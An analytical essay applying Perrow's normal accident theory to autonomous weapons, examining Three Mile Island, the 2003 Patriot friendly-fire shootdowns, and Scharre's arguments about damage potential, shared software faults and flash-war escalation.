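# Normal Accidents in Autonomous Weapons Systems

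## Perrow's theory of normal accidents and the Three Mile Island case

Normal accident theory seeks to explain why some hazardous technologies fail disastrously even when competent people run them with care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it as a book in 1984. He argued that in certain systems several small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and he called the result a normal accident, or system accident. Three decades later, a few security researchers applied the theory to weapons that pick their own targets. John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) spoke on it at a conference in New York in 2014. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developed the argument at length in *Autonomous Weapons and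 Operational Risk* (2016). He concluded that militaries can reduce the risk of such accidents but never remove it, and that a failing weapon could kill friendly troops or civilians or escalate a crisis. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) reached a similar conclusion and added that teaming people with machines would not be enough by itself to prevent unintended harm.

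An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. Scharre distinguishes three degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. The remote crew of a Reaper drone, for example, decides on every missile. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire by itself while a sailor watches. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The Israeli Harpy, a drone with a warhead, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal and then dives on the source. Phalanx in its automatic mode and Harpy both meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. In practice, the degrees of control differ in how long a failing weapon can keep operating before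 somebody corrects it.

### Complexity and coupling

In the second edition of *Normal accidents*, Perrow (1999) traced system accidents to two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned and hidden ways. In one of his examples, an oil tanker scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi, and the gash happened to lie where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, worked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. No designer had meant to link the hull to the engine room, and the crew could not have known that a slight jar had done so. They spread the oil when they turned water hoses on the fire.

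Perrow distrusted backup equipment, the usual defence against failure. Every added part can interact with the others, and a single cause may disable both a part and its backup, which engineers call a common-mode failure. He cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had argued that the complexity designers added to guard against common-mode failures was causing more of them.

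Tight coupling means that parts have no slack between them, so one failure quickly causes the next. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Recovery depends on safeguards planned in advance, whereas the staff of a loosely coupled system can often improvise.

Perrow held that accidents are unavoidable only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex in his sense, but its staff can put things off while they find out what went wrong. A dam is tightly coupled and may fail fast, but engineers mostly know how dams fail and can build against it. When a system has both properties, operators can't easily see the fault and don't have time to look for it. Perrow put nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, space missions and military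 early-warning systems in this class. UNIDIR judged that at least some autonomous weapons would likely belong there too, or be part of larger systems that do.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor that failed had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried hot water under high pressure from the core to the steam generators, where its heat boiled the water in the second circuit. The resulting steam drove the turbine.

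At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. Scharre, following Perrow's book, says moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which then shut the pumps off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* is less definite, citing only a mechanical or electrical failure. The turbine shut down and emergency pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, confirms that both lines were out of service. Most likely somebody had forgotten to reopen the valves after a test. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed, and nobody has explained why the operators missed the other.

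The primary circuit could not shed its heat, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, though radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat. At about thirteen seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to shut, but it stuck open. The control panel indicated that it had closed.

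From then on the operators misjudged how much coolant was in the core. They had no gauge for it and relied on the water level in the pressurizer, the tank beneath the relief valve. As pressure fell, water in the core turned to steam and pushed more water up into that tank, so the level rose while the core was losing coolant. Emergency injection pumps had come on automatically, but the operators cut the flow back because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. They found the closed emergency valves after eight minutes. It took two hours and twenty minutes for anyone to stop the leak through the relief valve by closing a second valve behind it. By then over a third of the coolant had escaped and fuel rods had begun to rupture. The NRC puts the average extra dose to the two million people nearby at about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports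 no detectable health effects.

Scharre's retelling departs from this record in several places. He describes the control rods as graphite, an error already present in Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). The rods contained an alloy of silver, indium and cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, whereas graphite slows neutrons and helps to keep the reaction going in reactors that use it. Scharre also writes that the relief valve's indicator light failed, but Perrow explained that it worked as designed. The light showed whether the valve had been sent a signal to close, and nothing on the panel showed whether the valve had closed. Scharre counts the closed emergency valves as part of the root cause, although they seem to have made little difference to the outcome.

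Scharre's most important error is to fit the whole sequence, including the loss of a third of the water, into the first thirteen seconds. By then the relief valve had only just failed to close, and the water drained away over more than an hour and a half. The crew had enough time to close the valve but no reason to think it was open. Three Mile Island is therefore strong evidence of how hidden interactions affect operators, but rather weaker evidence about coupling. The damage came from the slow leak, although some parts of the plant were certainly tightly coupled. Perrow noted that the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in rival designs.

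Some engineers may have foreseen the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the injection pumps for the same reason. Their reactor was running at only nine percent of capacity, and they found the fault before the core was damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened. By then Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had also described much the same sequence of events in writing.

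Perrow reported all of this in his 1981 article, but argued that warnings of this kind stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 event reports a year, and the engineers who held up the memo had a reasonable technical worry that following it would overfill the pressurizer. When the firm did send out new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant and had to be revised. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins was not persuaded. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he set Perrow's explanation against one that blames management, above all for failing to pass on information. Hopkins appears to have the better case on the valve, since it had already failed at least eleven times at other plants. Perrow's general point still holds, because no organisation can act on every warning it receives, though researchers who study high-reliability organisations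 think some come close enough.

### Two readings of "inevitable"

Perrow called system accidents inevitable but said in the same passage that this was not "a statement of frequency". He remarked that people die only once, yet dying is still normal. Scharre likewise writes that such accidents may be unlikely and yet inevitable over a long enough time. On this reading, the claim is close to arithmetic. If each use of a system carries an independent chance p of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows. If p is one in ten thousand, the chance is about 1 percent over a hundred uses and about 63 percent over ten thousand. The same is true of simple devices such as rifles and toasters, so a military cannot decide which weapons to avoid from inevitability in this sense alone.

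A stronger reading is that accidents will be frequent enough, or grave enough, to matter. Supporting it requires an accident rate and an estimate of harm, and Scharre concedes that designers often cannot predict the rate for a complex system. Perrow once forecast a rate for American nuclear power. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more in the next five years, or four hundred reactor-years of operation, which is one for every twenty-five reactor-years. The forecast is hard to check because he gave no test for what counts as a near accident, but the NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at an American commercial plant. The worse accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima happened in other countries.

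Even on the weak reading, accidents are inevitable only given the characteristics of the system, which people can change. Perrow thought, for example, that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

Perrow's policy advice depends on the strong reading of his theory. In the book's last chapter, he weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives and sorted the technologies into three groups. He thought society could tolerate some, such as chemical plants and aviation, with modest improvements. It should restrict and redesign others, such as marine transport, where the risk was higher but doing without would cost too much. It should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He admitted that the scoring was impressionistic, and it counted harm to passengers, bystanders and future generations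 but not to operators. His case against nuclear power rested largely on the cost of alternatives. Perrow pointed out that the plants supplied about twelve percent of American electricity, while utilities had more than twice that much non-nuclear capacity standing by for peak demand. In a later essay on Fukushima for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he still held that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist.

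The obvious alternative to an autonomous weapon is a similar weapon with a human in the loop. Its drawback is whatever a military loses when an attack comes too fast for a person to approve each shot, or when the enemy jams the radio link. Scharre asks militaries to make nearly this comparison, but he does not conclude that they should abandon autonomous weapons.

### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

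The main objection to the theory is that its two central terms, complexity and tight coupling, have no agreed measure. Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the concepts are too poorly defined to make clear which accidents the theory covers, and that it covers very few if read strictly. Almost any accident will fit the theory if an analyst can decide afterward that the system must have been complex and tightly coupled.

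Perrow's theory began with interacting failures but has since been applied much more loosely. In 1981 Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" interchangeably, though his book separates them. The 1981 article also distinguished normal accidents from "discrete" ones, in which a single part or person fails and the trouble does not multiply. Scharre presents the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as normal accidents, while granting that each had a discrete cause, a faulty seal for Challenger and falling foam for Columbia. Perrow himself blamed the Challenger launch on managers who overrode their engineers. Yet he also wrote approvingly of Scott Snook's study of how American jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, an event Snook called a normal accident without any failures.

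The best reply is to measure complexity and coupling before counting accidents. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted how few tests of the theory had been run since 1984 and reported a new one. Frederick Wolf modelled each refinery as a network of process units, pipes and control points, and used the model to calculate how many states the plant could be in. According to Sammarco's summary in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. Wolf's companion analysis, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), covered 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997. It found that the resources available to a plant, which he took as a sign of slack, were significantly related to its record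 of accidental releases (p = .01).

The theory can therefore be tested, and it passed a test in refineries. It is less certain how much that proves, because one of Wolf's collaborators told Perrow that the largest and most complex refineries in the sample were also the oldest, at around seventy years, and old plants may leak for reasons unrelated to complexity. An accidental release can also happen without several failures interacting. An index built from refinery pipework cannot be applied directly to a weapon. Sammarco tried to develop a measure of complexity for computer systems, using counts of the dependencies among a program's variables. Thirty-two people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting controller and found the complex ones harder to predict, observe and use. This supports the claim that complexity hides what a system is doing, but the experiment did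 not measure accidents.

Coupling can be measured in time. At Three Mile Island, an engineer could compare the two or three minutes before the steam generators boiled dry with the eight minutes the operators took to find the closed valves. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, an engineer can similarly estimate how many attacks it could complete, and how quickly, before a person noticed something was wrong and stopped it. Complexity is harder to measure because nobody has thought to count the interactions that matter most.

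## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence missile units shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen. Scharre presents the shootdowns as normal accidents involving a highly automated weapon. They are a harder test of normal accident theory than Three Mile Island because the Army had known about several of the faults for years.

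### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

A Patriot unit has a radar, a set of missile launchers and a control station with a crew of about three. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies whatever the radar is tracking and sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer with a coded signal. The computer then recommends whether to fire, and an operator decides. In automatic mode, the computer carries out every step and fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot therefore has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and a human on the loop in automatic mode, which is the only mode in which it counts as an autonomous weapon.

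John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalled asking an engineer at the prime contractor where the automatic mode's firing logic had come from. The engineer said the firm had adapted it from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, far above any friendly aircraft. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify.

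Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, unable to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. The Army first instructed crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for Patriot units to shoot at them in semi-automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the human side of automation and urged the Army to be cautious with the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training.

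### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (23:48 UTC on 22 March), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

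The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system had misidentified a Tornado that was descending to land. Its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many models available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

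An IFF reply would have prevented the mistake. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted system called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not answer. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, which would not necessarily have set off a warning in the cockpit. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, which the inquiry counted as another contributory factor. But the codes might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power.

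The inquiry also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, which here means that the battery was largely cut off from the air-defence network, not that it operated without human control. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The poor connection may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes.

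The rules of engagement let the crew fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) put the time at less than ten seconds. The difference affects how tightly coupled the system appears, because a crew with a minute could have asked somebody else. The American investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed their rules and fired in what they took to be self-defence, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

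### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted targets checked a second time before Patriot fired again. They had units put their launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without being able to shoot.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were passing Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. Patriot screens showed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". The director meant only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, a launcher would fire once it was ready. The Patriots destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

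Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, added details from unnamed Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). The screens showed the supposed missile heading for the battery that fired, and more than one radar seemed to confirm it. The crew could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at missile or aircraft speed, but the battery launched its interceptors before anyone checked. About a hundred miles to the south, the other F/A-18 also appeared as a missile on a Patriot screen. That battery received an order to launch, but its officers looked at the flight data first and held their fire.

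The official account emphasizes the launchers less. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile. Each became more confident because of the others' reports, and the command centre then ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though Central Command's summary did not say how.

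Nobody has established why the interceptor hit the aircraft. Hawley infers that it switched on its own seeker as it neared the missile's predicted position, found nothing there and picked up the F/A-18 instead, which "was simply in the wrong place". Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, and Central Command did not explain how operators had confused a jet with a much faster missile. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), writes that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the false track came from the jet itself, and the hit was less of a coincidence than Hawley suggests.

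In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

Sources disagree about which mode the batteries were in. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called the way units operated "largely automatic". But the British summary describes a crew who decided to launch, which sounds like semi-automatic mode. The batteries may have been on automatic for ballistic missiles but not for anti-radiation missiles. The F/A-18 shootdown is therefore reasonably good evidence about autonomous weapons, while the Tornado shootdown may be a case of people approving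 an attack based on a computer's mistake.

### Two failure rates

Hawley counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a failure rate of 18 percent. Ding puts the rate at three in twelve, or 25 percent, but he includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

The Defense Science Board instead considered how many encounters were possible between coalition aircraft and Patriot units, and put the number in the millions. It seems to have multiplied 41,000 flights by about 60 units, which gives about 2.5 million. Two shootdowns would then be fewer than one per million encounters. The real number of encounters was presumably smaller, because many flights never came near most of the batteries. The Board lists up to 40 American and 22 allied units, whereas the U.S. Army counted 41 and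 13, but this difference hardly changes the result.

Both rates are correct. The 18 percent is the share of Patriot launches that were aimed at friendly aircraft, while the rate per encounter is the share of meetings between a Patriot unit and a friendly aircraft that ended in a shootdown. They differ so much because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. If Patriot had engaged ninety Iraqi missiles instead of nine, two mistakes would have been about 2 percent of launches, even with Patriot no better at recognising aircraft. A commander who wants to know how many friendly aircraft Patriot will shoot down in the next war needs the rate per encounter and an estimate of the air traffic. Either rate could be far off, because each is based on only two shootdowns.

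The rate per encounter also makes the computer look more accurate than it was. According to Riggs, the Army's published record left out hundreds of false missile tracks. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot at what turned out to be a Navy F-18. The day after White's death, fifteen ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot him down. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Much of the low rate was therefore due to people holding their fire, and an autonomous weapon with no human in the loop would have had no one to do that.

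### Were they normal accidents?

Hawley thinks accidents like these are normal in Perrow's sense, and the Tornado shootdown fits well in some respects. The aircraft's silent IFF would probably have done no harm if the criteria for classifying a target as a missile had been narrower, or if the Patriot crew had been able to see the wider air picture. The missing communications equipment seems to have weakened two safeguards at once, the air picture and the Mode 1 codes, which makes it a plausible common-mode failure. In the F/A-18 case, the standby order was a safeguard that gave commanders a chance to stop a launch, but it also meant that a routine order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. The director misunderstood the state of the system, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had.

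Little of this was new. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and that the Board "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it. In July 2003 an Army briefing had already described electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley found that Patriot had misclassified what it tracked in several operational tests, and that operators never learned of this in training. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs acknowledges that false missile tracks had also appeared at a battery in Jordan before the invasion, but that units in Kuwait did not receive the warning.

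Hawley had also predicted the human part of the failure. Hawley considered automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, a main cause of the shootdowns. An Army board of inquiry described a culture of "trusting the system without question" and criticised training that consisted of rote drills. After the war, Hawley gave the 1992 paper to the officer who had led the inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

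Automation bias explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. The crew that fired on the F/A-18 had a display that would have shown the object's speed, and another battery did check its data and did not fire. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and almost no other information, so it is hard to say what they should have done differently in the time they had, other than wait. Hawley also warned against blaming the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do.

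Perrow's reply to this sort of evidence is that warnings stand out only afterwards. That reply is weaker here than at Three Mile Island, because the same faults kept appearing in the Army's own tests and exercises, not in one memo among thousands. Still, nobody seems to have foreseen the particular combinations. Hawley says that human factors specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak at predicting when or how often. Both shootdowns probably qualify as normal accidents if the term requires only an unforeseen combination of failures, but neither does if it requires that the organisation could not reasonably have prevented them.

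### Ding's rival explanation

Ding argues that accidents often begin when contractors design the software, years before the military uses the weapon. In his view, the usual theories start too late because they examine only what a military does with a weapon it already has. American defence contractors have generally followed a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements first, then design, build and test, and the people who will use the system have input only near the end. Ding sees three ways in which this leads to accidents: screens and controls are confusing, developers miss hazards that users would have spotted, and by the time testing reveals a hazard, it is too late or too expensive to change the design.

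He traces the Patriot failures back to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software. Raytheon followed the waterfall process and left operators to deal with whatever the computer could not handle, and nobody tested whether operators could do this until the design was nearly complete. Government auditors had found that the Army went ahead with production of an earlier stage of Patriot despite major problems in tests. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already paid for it.

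Ding also gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. That accident had a single, well-understood cause, and Perrow's theory adds little to the explanation.

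Ding grants that Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown best, because he thinks the false tracks were hard to predict during development. He thinks the Tornado and F-16 incidents were more preventable, since operators and pilots knew about the identification problems. Unlike Perrow's theory, this view explains why known faults went uncorrected for so long.

Ding's argument does not explain everything about the Tornado shootdown, however. Ding presents the poor IFF performance as a failure of Raytheon's technology, but the British inquiry found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked and that the fault was on the aircraft. Better software development also would not have delivered the missing communications equipment or made planners consider the Patriots' positions when they drew up the return route. The Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles are much stronger evidence for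 Ding, because developers who had talked to users earlier might have let them adjust the criteria to the enemy they faced.

Ding's four cases also do not show that the waterfall process makes weapons more dangerous. Three are accidents, and the fourth, in which developers worked closely with users, is a program for scheduling flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Testing the claim would require the accident records of similar weapons developed in different ways. Ding himself says that his explanation is partly compatible with Perrow's, because a bad development process can leave a military with a complex and tightly coupled weapon.

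### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and there were no more launches during the invasion. The Army later gave battalions better communications and improved the software that classifies aircraft. But Hawley wrote that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested new software in 2006.

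Hawley reported some progress by 2017. The Army had accepted that Patriot was sometimes wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and begun teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

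The Pentagon's own test office, DOT&E, also found in its 2017 tests, as it had in three earlier rounds, that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. An earlier DOT&E report had noted that there was no money to fix the problem and that managers had decided to accept the risk to the test results, which is the kind of behaviour Ding describes. The following year DOT&E reported continued training shortfalls and new problems in how people and the system worked together.

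According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army has since stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of the friendly-fire incidents, although the system still has it. If Hawley is right that semi-automatic mode is too slow for ballistic missiles, this change may have reduced protection against them. An order to ready the launchers should no longer fire them. The change might not have saved the Tornado, because the crew chose to launch, according to the British account.

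## Scharre's argument about damage and escalation

After the two Patriot shootdowns, people could stop the batteries from firing again. In the 2016 report, Scharre considers weapons that give nobody that chance. He leaves aside whether they would be lawful or moral and assumes that they do their job lawfully under most conditions. He then compares them with similar weapons that wait for a person's approval. His argument runs roughly as follows:

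1. Complex, tightly coupled weapons will sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted, however carefully engineers design and test them.
2. A failing weapon that needs approval for each attack stops when the person stops approving. A failing autonomous weapon can go on attacking until somebody regains control or it runs out of ammunition.
3. Weapons of the same type run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them.
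4. In war, an enemy looks for such flaws, and each side's weapons meet opposing systems that nobody could test them against.
5. An autonomous weapon therefore carries a greater risk of mass fratricide, civilian deaths or unwanted escalation than its human-approved counterpart.

Scharre does not call for a ban, but he thinks the military need for such a weapon would have to be very high. Only the first step of his argument comes from Perrow. The second and third steps require only an ordinary software error with a single cause, like the Patriot timing error at Dhahran, so much of the argument would hold even if normal accident theory were wrong.

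In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compares the danger of autonomous weapons to that of a runaway gun. When a small catch inside a machine gun wears down, the gun can keep firing after the gunner releases the trigger, and the only way to stop it is to break the ammunition belt. In 2007, a runaway South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a firing range. That gun probably swung towards them by chance, whereas a failing autonomous weapon would aim at its targets. The book adds cases from automated trading and replies to critics.

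### Damage potential

Damage potential is the harm a failing system could do before it stops or a person corrects it. It depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to correct it. Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack enemy radars. HARM is an American missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, while Harpy searches for one by itself. The other two are hypothetical: a reusable drone that sends each target to a person for approval, and a similar drone that does not. Suppose all four have the same fault and mistake friendly or civilian equipment for enemy radars.

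| Weapon | Search | Wrong targets it could hit | When a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes, narrow area | One | Before each launch |
| Harpy | Over 2.5 hours, wide area | One | Before each launch, but perhaps not during the flight |
| Drone with approval | Hours, wide area | One per approval | Before each shot |
| Drone without approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, up to thousands of miles | As many as its missiles allow | After the mission |

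A HARM and a Harpy can each hit only one wrong target, but the Harpy is more likely to find one because it searches a wider area for 150 minutes, compared with 4.5 minutes for the HARM. If wrong targets appeared at a steady rate, the longer search alone would give the Harpy about 33 times as many chances to hit one. Scharre counts this as greater damage potential, although the difference is in the probability of hitting a wrong target. The worst case grows only when one weapon carries several missiles, or when a military has launched many Harpies and cannot recall them.

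The approval step helps only if the person can see the mistake. There was a person in the loop when the crew shot down the Tornado, but the screen showed the wrong symbol. Scharre grants that a person may not prevent the first wrong attack, but expects the person to prevent later ones.

### Small odds and shared faults

Scharre imagines telling policymakers that an autonomous weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces, which they might reasonably consider safe. But if that chance applies to each encounter, the weapon could cause hundreds of such attacks in a campaign with millions of encounters. For example, with p = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000,000 independent encounters, the expected number of attacks is np = 100, and at least one is almost certain.

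The estimate's accuracy depends on the value of p. The Defense Science Board's figures imply about 2.5 million encounters in 2003. At Scharre's rate, these would have led to 250 Patriot shootdowns, but there were two.

It is hard to estimate p by testing. To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble war. Expert judgement may be no more reliable. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

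Shared faults can make accidents much rarer and much worse without changing the average number of failures. Suppose a military sends out 1,000 identical weapons, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that day. On average one fails, whether the faults are independent or shared. If they are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one weapon fails, but only about a one in ten million chance that ten or more do. If all 1,000 share one fault and meet the condition that triggers it together, every weapon fails on one day in 1,000, on average, and none fail on the other days. Because failures are so rare, the weapons look safe for a long time.

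Real weapons would usually fall somewhere in between, because they would not all meet the same conditions at once. But sometimes they do, as when eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment crossed the international date line and, Scharre reports, lost all their onboard computers.

Scharre contrasts this with people, whose mistakes vary, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. That is true of people who judge independently, but less so of people reading the same software, as when two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook one F/A-18 for a missile.

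### From accident to escalation

An autonomous weapon operates against an enemy, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. Opponents hide their software from each other, so neither side can test how their systems will interact. They also send each other false data and exploit predictable behaviour. Each side has reason to act first, which leaves less time for checks.

Scharre adds that a reusable drone, unlike Harpy, can patrol during a crisis. If it fired on a legitimate target before its government had decided to fight, it could start a war. He uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that escalates beyond human control in this way.

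Simple rules can produce a spiral. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes two online booksellers whose programs set prices for the same book. Once a day, the first program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and a few hours later the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it eventually passed $23 million. Reaching that price from $100 would take about 52 days. The price could climb that high even at this slow pace because nobody was watching the programs.

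The 2010 flash crash involved many more programs. On 6 May, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, the investment firm Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. By 2:45 the Dow Jones index had lost nearly a tenth of its value. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon recovered.

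That account follows the US regulators' investigation, which other researchers have disputed. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, admitted trying to move the price on the day of the crash by using a program to place and cancel large orders. But his program was reportedly off during the steepest fall, and he kept trading this way for five more years. Traders were also unusually nervous about European debt. Scharre thinks all of these factors probably contributed.

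The crash is good evidence that separately designed systems can drive one another to a result that none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about how a conflict between such systems would end, because a stock exchange can pause all the traders together and cancel trades afterwards. No one has that authority over two armies, and no one can cancel a missile strike. The trading firm Knight Capital is a closer parallel to a single runaway weapon. In 2012 its new program began losing money as soon as the market opened. The staff knew at once but had no switch to turn it off, and the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

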